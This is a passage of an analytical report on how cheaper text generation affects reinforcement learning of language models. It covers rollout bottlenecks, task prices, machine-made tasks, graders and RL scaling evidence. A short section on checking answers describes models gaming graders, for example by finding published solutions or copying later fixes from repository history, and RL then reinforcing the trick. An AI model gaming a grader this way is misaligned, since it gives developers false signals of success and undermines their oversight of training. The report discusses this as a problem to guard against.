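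There is also little evidence about how the methods combine. A developer can't multiply APRIL's gain by TLT's, because both use time that chips spend waiting for long rollouts. Combining asynchronous training with partial rollouts makes the data older than either would alone, and low-precision generation then adds mismatch. Most tests also used small models. Of the representative methods whose model size the survey gives, only LlamaRL used a model with more than 32 billion weights.

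Most of the large gains are measured against a synchronous system, which leading developers no longer use. A lab that already overlaps generation and training will gain less from the next improvement in inference, as Iso and colleagues found with their draft model, unless it also reassigns chips between the two.

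## What limits training once generation is cheap

A faster generator speeds up learning only if the trainer was short of rollouts and the model learns something from the extra ones. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published four experiments that show what else can limit training. They trained large open models to fix software bugs, using open-source RL software, and recorded how much of the time the trainer spent waiting for rollouts.

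| Model | Training chips | Generating chips | Trainer's time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30% to 60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, with partial rollouts | 32 | 64 | 60% |

The Qwen models have 235 billion weights. GLM-5 comes from Z.ai. Every run was short of rollouts, even the one with three chips generating rollouts for every chip training the model. This supports the case for cheaper generation, but the shortages had different causes, and cheaper tokens would have addressed only some of them.

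### Why the trainers waited

In the run with 192 generating chips, each training step needed 512 rollouts (16 attempts at each of 32 problems). Rollout lengths varied so much that the researchers started far more than they needed, stopped once enough had finished, and discarded any that were unfinished or had crashed. They discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. Cheaper generation makes this kind of waste less expensive, but it is different from the waste of rollouts that finish and turn out to be uninformative.

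The trainer in that run could process 2.75 rollouts a second, and the generator supplied 1.95. A generator 1.41 times as fast would have kept the trainer fully busy. Any further speed would have gone unused without more training capacity.

The tasks in the GLM-5 run were too easy. For an average of 55% of the problems, all of the model's attempts succeeded. The model can't learn from a group of attempts with identical scores, so the system filtered those groups out, and the average reward stayed flat. Meanwhile, each rollout took more compute as the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51.

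By a rough calculation, replacing the problems that were too easy would have helped slightly more than doubling the generator's speed. The trainer was busy 26% of the time. If none of the problems had been too easy, the same generator would have delivered 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as many useful rollouts, and the trainer would have been busy 58% of the time. Doubling the generator's speed without changing the problems would have kept the trainer busy 52% of the time. Harder problems usually need longer rollouts, though, which would reduce the gain from replacing the easy ones. With both changes, useful rollouts would have arrived faster than the trainer could process them.

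The division of chips also contributed to the wait. If throughput is proportional to the number of chips, moving 75 of the 128 training chips to generation would have balanced generation and training and delivered about 1.6 times as many rollouts, without any improvement in inference. The remaining 53 chips might not have had enough memory to train the model. Still, a trainer can sit idle because the chips are poorly divided as well as because generation takes a lot of compute.

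### Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty

Developers can avoid much of the GLM-5 run's waste by measuring how often the model solves each task and training on tasks with a success rate in a middle range. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that build training tasks for them. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. A task might be worth dropping once the success rate reaches about 70%. The best task collections cover a range of difficulties, because some tasks the model never solves today become useful after more training. But a task the model never solves may be impossible, and the only way to rule that out is for a second person to solve it without seeing the answer.

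Cheaper generation makes hard tasks more useful for training. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, only 28% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success, but 73% of groups of 64 do. Chen and colleagues mention using 64 attempts for writing GPU kernels, compared with the usual 8 or 16 for other tasks. A developer that can afford larger groups can train on tasks that were previously too hard, which gives it more usable tasks.

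Developers also have to generate text to screen candidate tasks. Sixteen trial attempts at a task, at 100,000 tokens each, cost $1.60 at $1 per million tokens, so testing a million candidate tasks costs $1.6 million. The developer has to repeat some of these tests as the model improves, or estimate success rates from the rollouts it has already trained on.

Tasks that start at the right difficulty may not stay that way during training. In the run with 192 generating chips, the tasks were slightly too hard, and the number of problems with no successful attempts jumped after the first training step. Chen and colleagues think early exploration pushed the model away from solutions it could previously find. Success rates then recovered slowly.

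### Running the environments

A coding agent needs a sandbox for each rollout, and the sandboxes need computers to run on. In the Qwen3-235B Instruct run, the researchers attempted up to 960 rollouts at once, but some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour. When the researchers cut back to 96 rollouts, the generator had too little work to run efficiently.

The cause was a limit on their account with Modal, the company that supplied the sandboxes. After Modal raised the limit, the researchers confirmed that large numbers of sandboxes ran reliably. Kourabi and Patel report that infrastructure like that used for the Kimi models, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, can run more than 10,000 environments at once. Sandboxes therefore seem more like an expense and an engineering problem than a fixed limit on RL.

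Cheaper generation adds to the cost of running sandboxes by an amount that depends on where the saving comes from. Suppose 960 rollouts run at once and each takes 12 minutes, so 80 finish every minute. If the generator gains throughput by handling larger batches, it might run 1,920 rollouts at once, and the developer would need 1,920 sandboxes. If it writes each rollout faster instead, 960 sandboxes are still enough, but they must start up more often and the CPUs must do more work per minute.

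Faster writing also doesn't shorten the time spent on tools. If running tests takes four of the 12 minutes, doubling the writing speed shortens the rollout to eight minutes. The generator then finishes 1.5 times as many rollouts with the same number of sandboxes. Making the writing instantaneous would at most triple the number of rollouts.

Interrupting rollouts also causes problems. As in APRIL, the run with partial rollouts paused slow attempts and resumed them later with newer weights. An agent might be paused halfway through editing a set of files, so its sandbox had to keep running until the attempt resumed. If the sandbox broke down, the researchers marked the attempt as a failure, even though the model might have succeeded. Even when the sandbox kept running, the newer model had to continue from files that an older one had half changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed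 to the run's low success rate, but they didn't test it separately.

Outside software, the environment can cost far more than the tokens. Kourabi and Patel say a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 per experiment, a group of 64 attempts costs $32,000, so the price of the tokens hardly matters. Companies such as Periodic Labs therefore plan to test ideas in simulators first and take only the promising ones into the laboratory. Cheap generation helps propose and filter ideas, but the final result still has to come from an experiment.

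### What a good task costs

The tasks themselves have become expensive. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier labs pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许超, 2026), an account of a SemiAnalysis podcast recorded in July 2026, puts the price of the best software tasks above $10,000 and the leading labs' combined budget for RL environment data this year at well over $10 billion.

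Barber and Denain heard much lower typical prices, mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Prices vary partly because some buyers pay for exclusivity. Two founders told them that a task costs four to five times as much when sold to one lab exclusively as when sold to several. A $2,000 task would then cost $8,000 to $10,000, and much of that would pay for keeping it from competitors.

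Labour can also account for a five-figure price. Mechanize, which builds coding tasks, pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year and, according to Kan and colleagues, expects each to produce one good task a week. That is about $7,700 in pay per task, before other costs or profit. Engineers spend much of the week making the task hard enough, because frontier models solve most tasks an engineer can think of quickly.

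Compare this with the cost of attempting the task. If a developer generates 64 rollouts of 100,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, it pays

$$64 \times 100{,}000 \times \frac{\$1}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$6.40$$

For a $10,000 task, generation is then less than a thousandth of the combined cost. Halving the price of tokens would save $3.20.

The example understates how much generation matters, because developers use tasks more than once and rollouts are getting longer. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay published by Mechanize (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), assumes that each task is used five times across research and production runs, with 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens per use. It prices tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged Grok 4 customers at the time. The table keeps 64 rollouts per use and changes the other assumptions one at a time.

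| Use of the task | Cost of generation | Price of task | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, 100,000 tokens per rollout, $1 per million | $6.40 | $10,000 | 0.06% |
| Five times | $32 | $10,000 | 0.3% |
| Five times, 500,000 tokens per rollout | $160 | $10,000 | 1.6% |
| The same, at $15 per million | $2,400 | $10,000 | 19% |
| The same, with a cheaper task | $2,400 | $1,000 | 71% |
| Five times, 500,000 tokens, $1 per million, machine-made task | $160 | $20 | 89% |

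Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a lab can't sell the chip time it spends on rollouts. That is reasonable if customers would buy everything the lab can generate. Running the chips costs much less than the customer price. 许超 reports gross margins of more than 85% on sales through Anthropic's API, and at that margin, tokens priced at $15 would cost less than $2.25 to generate. Generation for the five uses would then cost at most $360, or about 3.5% of the total for a $10,000 task.

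Reuse is also limited, because a model learns less from a task as it gets better at it, and some tasks go out of date. Kan and colleagues say that a good coding task should now involve directing other agents, a way of working that had barely existed seven months earlier. Environments stay useful longer than individual tasks. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website replica at about $20,000, and labs reuse it for later models. If it supports 200 tasks, the replica adds only $100 to the cost of each. Barber and Denain heard a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. If that copy supported 300 tasks, it would still add only $1,000 to the cost of each.

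Reflection's RL run for Beam took up to 7.1 million GPU-hours and used nearly one million tasks. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the run cost up to about $21 million, or $21 per task. If Reflection had paid $1,000 for each task, the tasks would have cost nearly $1 billion, almost fifty times as much as the run. Training on that scale makes sense only if most tasks are cheap, and Reflection had AI agents turn public software changes into tasks. Expensive tasks probably make up a small, specially chosen part of a lab's collection.

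A lab that saves money on tokens can spend it on more tasks, but suppliers may not be able to make them fast enough. $1 billion buys 100,000 tasks at $10,000 each, and 2,000 engineers working at Mechanize's pace would need about a year to make them. The founder of one task supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One supplier also said it couldn't earn more because it was hard to make more tasks of the required quality.

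Meta has tried to get around the shortage by assigning about 3,000 of its engineers to build RL tasks and environments full-time. At one good task a week each, they would produce about 150,000 a year. Kan and colleagues consider this a serious advantage over rival labs. Cheaper tokens would do little to help rivals catch up unless they also reduced the labour each task requires.

### Tasks made by machines

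Generation can replace some of that labour. Software is the easiest place to start because public repositories contain millions of changes that people have already made and tested. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of Python training tasks, was built from such changes. Its pipeline starts with 450,000 proposed changes from about 30,000 repositories and selects those that fixed a described problem and changed the tests. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the human fix. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and the fix breaks nothing else.

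This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one candidate in twenty. Even if a developer spent $1 on computing for each of the 450,000 candidates, each surviving task would cost only about $21. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, so the method works at a useful scale.

SWE-smith gets more tasks from each repository by breaking working code. A language model introduces a subtle error or undoes an old fix, or a simple program removes a loop or swaps two branches. SWE-smith then checks that the change makes at least one existing test fail. It can also combine several small bugs into a harder task that spans many files. Breaking code is easier than repairing it, so a model can create problems that it can't reliably solve.

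Erdil and colleagues doubt that this is the best use of a lab's money. They argue that compute and task quality are complements. If a lab will spend $2,400 on compute for a task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on the task and get a poor result from that compute. They expected labs to favour quality over quantity within about a year and to pay a few thousand dollars per task. The prices Kan and colleagues reported eleven months later fit that forecast, at least for the best coding tasks. Mechanize sells such tasks, though, so it benefits if labs accept the argument.

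Their reasoning also implies that cheaper tokens favour machine-made tasks. If tokens become ten times cheaper and rollouts stay the same length, the computing cost of each task falls from $2,400 to $240. A mediocre task then wastes much less money, so there is less reason to spend thousands of dollars on a better one. Longer rollouts would offset these savings. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that transcripts were growing fivefold a year, which would cancel most of a tenfold price cut within a year and a half.

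Quality depends partly on realism. Kan and colleagues complain that experts who have to invent difficult tasks often produce contrived ones, with instructions so detailed that no one would give them to a colleague. They think recordings of people at work are a better starting point, which is why AI companies want them so badly. Machine-made environments can be worse. A researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that most replicas of websites are buggy, hastily generated and useless for training.

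The number of tasks a lab needs depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who leads work on agents and RL environments at the data company Scale AI, says that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". If he is right, a lab needs new tasks for almost every kind of work, and good coding tasks won't make up for missing accounting ones. Scale AI sells RL environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Beam also improved at web research without training on any search tasks, which is evidence that transfer can go further than Rane suggests.

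Models might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment and still fall short at real work. Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, described this more pessimistic possibility to Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He thinks it is unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation. If it did happen, generating more rollouts in artificial environments would not close the gap.

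The production of training data seems to be only partly automated. At Mercor, which hires experts to write tasks and grading criteria for AI developers, inference has become a large expense, but most of the revenue still goes to people. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include the outside experts, who receive about two-thirds of revenue, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so the experts received roughly $410 million.

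### Checking answers

A rollout is of little use in RL if nobody can tell whether it succeeded. Tests can check this for much software work, though not completely. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the same tests while some are much better engineered. Most professional work has no tests, so developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a language model uses to grade the result.

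Models can now draft the rubrics as well as apply them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that people still wrote most rubrics and that labs preferred human-made data. By July, Kan and colleagues were describing a method that starts with recordings of many people doing roughly the same job, typically thousands of them. A language model can produce a nearly complete rubric from these recordings in one attempt, though a person still has to review it and weight each criterion. Recordings can also show the state a program should be in when the job is done, which lets software check the result without a judge.

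Cheaper generation helps with grading by language models. Chen and colleagues note that such judges are slower than simple tests, and grading was a noticeable part of Xiaomi's RL costs. With cheaper tokens, a developer can run a judge for longer on each answer or use several judges. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Judges built from the same model, or trained on similar data, are likely to share many mistakes.

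A checker's errors do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a task half the time, 98% of the accepted answers are right, but if it solves the task 2% of the time, only about half are. Generating ten times as many rollouts multiplies both the right and wrong accepted answers by ten, so the proportion doesn't improve. A developer that uses cheap generation to move to harder tasks therefore needs better checkers.

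Models also learn to exploit grading errors. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a trick that earns full marks without solving the task, 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 100,000 are nearly certain to. RL then reinforces the trick, most strongly when the other attempts in the group have failed. Extra rollouts can therefore make the finished model worse if the developer doesn't notice the trick.

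The people Barber and Denain spoke to consistently named models cheating the grader as their main concern about quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A model might, for instance, search for a published solution or copy the fix from a repository's later history. Suppliers said they have to revise a grader many times before it is hard to cheat. These accounts show that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure how often it happens or how much training it ruins. Cheap generation can help prevent cheating, because a supplier can run thousands of trial attempts before selling the task, but a person or another model still has to recognise the tricks among the successful attempts.

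Better judges can help a lot, as they did in Beam's conversation training, but Reflection still needed new human ratings. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, told Dwarkesh Patel that progress might stay gradual partly because models can't check themselves well enough. On tasks where this is true, cheaper tokens let a lab generate more attempts and more model evaluations of them, but the lab still needs people or experiments to tell which evaluations are correct.

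## How much capability extra reinforcement learning buys

If a developer has enough suitable tasks and reliable graders, cheaper generation lets it do more RL. The benefit depends on how fast scores rise with more RL compute and whether they eventually stop rising.

### Ord's estimate from the o1 charts

The best-known estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One plots the model's score on the AIME maths competition against the compute used for RL, and the other plots it against the compute the model used to answer. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic axis covering a range of about 100 times. The scores lie close to a straight line in each, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from the charts that 100 times more inference compute raises the score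 from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%.

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so inference adds 30 points per step and RL adds 16.5. To add the same 60 points as inference, RL needs 60/16.5 ≈ 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times more compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points per step, which gives exactly four steps, or 10,000 times. A difference of 1.5 points in the slope, which is about the limit of how precisely anyone can read such a chart, more than doubles the answer.

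In general, if inference adds *a* points per tenfold step and RL adds *b*, then

$$\text{increase in RL needed} = (\text{increase in inference})^{a/b}$$

With *a*/*b* = 2, tripling inference is worth about nine times more RL.

Ord checks this against later models. A chart from o3's launch shows a similar AIME score over the course of o1's training and then o3's. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training compute, or 15.5 points per increase. OpenAI also used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1. By the rule, this should help as much as using about three times as many tokens per answer, and in OpenAI's charts o1 does need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score.

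He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. This is a weaker check, because he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and notes only that a further tenfold increase would fit the result. In the o1-to-o3 comparison, some of the gain may have come from improvements OpenAI made to its tasks and methods between the two models.

Even with such a shallow slope, scaling up RL was worthwhile at first because developers had done so little of it that doing more barely raised total compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL took o3's total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 to 11 times pre-training compute, or 5.5 times as much. In November 2025, he expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability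 before RL became too expensive to scale much further. Beam and Inkling 2 Small have since used more chip time for RL than for pre-training, so cheaper rollouts now save their developers a significant amount of money.

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) offers a possible reason for the poor returns. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and the model may write 10,000 tokens to get it. Late in pre-training, the model gets about three bits from each token, roughly 30,000 times as much. This difference would flatten the RL line only if the information per token in RL kept shrinking as training grew, since a fixed disadvantage would just shift the line to the right. That may well happen, because developers keep moving to longer tasks, and a task of a million tokens still ends in one pass or fail. Ord warns against relying too heavily on this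 argument, because knowing whether an attempt succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI doubts that the charts can support a figure like 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, there are few data points, and slopes of this kind often depend on details that outsiders don't know. The missing numbers are the least serious of these problems, since Ord reproduces a later version of the charts in which OpenAI had restored relative numbers, and they confirm the hundredfold range. The other two problems remain, and every training curve Ord uses comes from one company and one maths competition.

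A larger objection is that the slope can change with the RL algorithm. Epoch AI points to experiments in which a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If a better algorithm doubled OpenAI's slope from 15 to 30 points per tenfold increase in RL, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL rather than Ord's 10,000. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient at the time of o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of the training cost. The experiments it cites used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that slopes can vary widely but not what a frontier developer's slope is now.

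Ord's estimate therefore reasonably describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models improved at competition maths, but it's a poor basis for predicting runs that use newer algorithms and very different tasks.

### ScaleRL and the ceiling

The experiments Epoch AI cites are the most systematic public study of how RL results improve with compute. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 maths problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. A standard run used 80 chips, 64 of them to generate rollouts.

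The researchers began by comparing design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed its ingredients one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally they trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They found that the share of attempts that succeed, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, *C*:

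$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting success rate and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*₍mid₎ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. As Ord also assumes, the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, similar to the one in OpenAI's charts.

When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, the formula gave a ceiling of 64.5% and closely predicted the second half of the run. A power law, the kind of formula researchers normally use for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually succeed every time.

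Some of the choices that raise the ceiling also slow the model's progress towards it:

| Run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8-billion-weight model | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 rollouts instead of 768) | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

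Three repeat runs suggest a margin of error of about two points for the ceiling. The gain from the larger model is well above that margin, and the other two gains are modestly above it.

Most other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how the trainer averages and rescales its updates, whether it penalises long answers, and the order in which it presents problems. Replacing the generator's weights during rollouts, as Reflection did for Beam, also helped mainly with speed. With the batch size fixed, changing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 made almost no difference to the speed or the ceiling. A developer that uses cheaper generation to make more attempts per problem may therefore gain little on problems the model can already sometimes solve.

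The division isn't exact, because the effect of a choice can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of their basic recipe from 52% to 61% by calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both the generator and the trainer, which reduces the mismatch between them. But removing this fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe hardly affected the 8-billion-weight model, though it did hurt the larger one. So with some recipes, a cheaper way of generating tokens that adds mismatch could reduce capability by more than any number of extra rollouts would recover.

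### What a pure saving does to the curve

If generation gets cheaper and nothing else changes, the same budget takes a run further along its curve but doesn't change *A*. The text of the study doesn't give the starting success rate, so this example assumes 30%. With the standard recipe, going from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours raises the success rate from 42% to 52%. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 raises it only from 58% to 60%, and it can't exceed 61% with any amount of compute.

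But a developer can also use the saving to switch to a slower recipe with a higher ceiling, such as training with longer answers. On the fitted curves, a budget of 20,000 GPU-hours gets short answers to 60.4% and long ones to only 55.8%, because the run with long answers is still far from its ceiling. Suppose rollouts used 70% of the compute and now need only a tenth as much. The same budget then does the work of 54,000 GPU-hours, which gets long answers to 62.8% and short ones to 60.9%. The developer gains 0.5 points by keeping short answers and 2.4 points by switching to long ones.

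Cheaper generation can therefore raise the performance ceiling indirectly, by making longer rollouts, larger batches or a larger model affordable. The larger model was the most attractive of the three in these experiments because it surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute, although it would have taken more compute to pre-train.

The ceilings apply to a fixed model that trains on the same set of problems again and again. Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of more training data to future work. Beam's RL run may have been 70 times as large as their longest run, and it drew on nearly a million tasks. Nobody has published a fitted ceiling for a run of that size.

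### New abilities or better reliability

There may be another ceiling, set by what the model could already do before RL. Researchers test for it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves an easy problem in 20% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. After RL, it solves the easy problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the easy one.

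Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more maths, coding and visual reasoning problems than their base models when given one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME, a base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

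Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Raising the number of rollouts per problem in training from 8 to 32 helped slightly at large *k*, but the base model still eventually came out ahead. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model widened the set of problems a small model could solve.

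If this holds generally, cheaper rollouts help a developer get more out of its base model, and going beyond that model's abilities takes better pre-training or a stronger teacher. Reliability is still very valuable, because a model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use to a customer who can't tell which attempt is right. But Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion weights after fairly short RL runs, and leave open whether much more training would change the result.

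ProRL, another 2025 study, supports the idea that more reinforcement learning would add new abilities. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. It used several techniques to keep the model's answers varied and its training stable over about 2,000 steps. A model that small probably has more left to learn than a frontier model, so the result is hard to extend to frontier models.

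Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how both sides had used pass@*k*. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they point out that most RL updates can't raise the score at large *k*. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Further training on the problem can only make the model's answers less varied. A falling score at large *k* may therefore hide new abilities gained from the same training.

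Between the fifth and twentieth passes of reinforcement learning on the same problems, a 7-billion-weight maths model's average score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. A few of these changes must be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

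Chen, Zheng and colleagues' other experiment avoids much of this difficulty. They updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, and its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on hard tests. When every rollout fails, an update can only push the model away from its wrong answers. GRPO wouldn't make that update, because it scores each rollout relative to the others in its group and these all scored the same. The result suggests that RL can expand the range of problems a small model can solve, and that ordinary recipes spend most of their compute on something else. It also means that a developer could waste cheap rollouts by running the same problems through the model too many times.

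### Agents and long tasks

RL may add more when the model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. For each kind of problem, they counted how many of 100 the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Problems | Base model | After RL | Newly solved | Lost |
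|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Five gains against one loss could easily be chance, because the numbers are small and the model also gained three maths problems and lost three without any training on maths. The comparison with imitation learning is more convincing. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same 200 problems, changing only the training method, from RL to imitating expert solutions. On the questions with dependent searches, the RL model solved nine that the imitator never solved, and the imitator solved only one that the RL model didn't.

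*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long task succeeds only if the model gets every step right, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will finish 37% of the time. RL would then have made the task feasible without teaching the model any new kind of step.

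This makes the dispute much less important for coding agents than for short maths problems. Epoch AI takes a similar view of tasks like those METR uses to test AI agents, many of which an earlier model couldn't complete with any amount of inference. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but RL can also make agents notice mistakes more reliably.

Studies of models' internal workings haven't settled how much capability RL adds. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in RL and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which answers a model gave but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. These findings can both be true because the two papers examined different features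 of the models.

The most relevant evidence for frontier models comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It trained its Composer 2 model by applying large-scale RL to Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose throughout the run on tasks outside the training set. Cursor concludes that RL made the model more consistent and also widened the range of problems it could solve. This result may differ from those of the small experiments because Cursor never trained on the same task twice, whereas the model in the overtraining study saw each problem 20 times.

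### Large runs in 2026

Several developers have reported that scores were still climbing late in RL. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes log-linear improvement on maths, competitive programming and software repair over thousands of steps, in a model with about a trillion weights. Microsoft had kept model-written text out of pre-training and started RL from a model that had never seen a reasoning trace, so the model had plenty of room to improve. The finished model scored 97% on the 2025 AIME, so it has almost no room left to improve on that test.

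Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, started from a much stronger model. It trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and which Moonshot had already put through extensive RL for coding. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) reports gains of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. The table shows the reported percentage scores for four of them, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for comparison.

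| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 | 50.0 | 5.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 4.5 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 5.8 | 57.9 |

Equal gains in points can represent different amounts of progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 failed 11.7% of the time and SWE-2 fails 7.2%, so RL removed more than a third of the failures. On Terminal-Bench 4, the same training closed only about a sixth of K3's gap to GPT-6 Astra.

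SWE-2 also shows that the gains from RL don't always come mainly from longer answers. Cognition reduced each rollout's reward in proportion to its cost, with a different penalty for each of the model's effort settings. Cognition reports that RL improved the model's whole trade-off between cost and performance, so users get better results at the same price. Ord compared the first reasoning models and found that most of the gain came from longer answers, but developers weren't yet training so hard to reduce costs.

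The gains can't all be attributed to more rollouts, because Cognition also used three times as many RL environments as it had for its previous model, and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its graders harder to exploit. It made generation cheaper with low-precision arithmetic and a draft model that it kept updating during the run. The result is good evidence that RL could still improve a very large, heavily trained model, but it doesn't show how much each extra unit of compute would add with the tasks and graders unchanged.

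Much smaller projects can get gains of the same size. *LEGO-RL* (2026) used only 2,699 training tasks to raise the score of a model with 35 billion weights by 5.8 to 9.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The gain depended on the agent program the model worked through. Another team's model scored 3.4 points above its base model in one such program and 0.4 below it in another, so a gain of a few points on one coding test may be weak evidence of how the model performs elsewhere.

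### From cheaper rollouts to benchmark points

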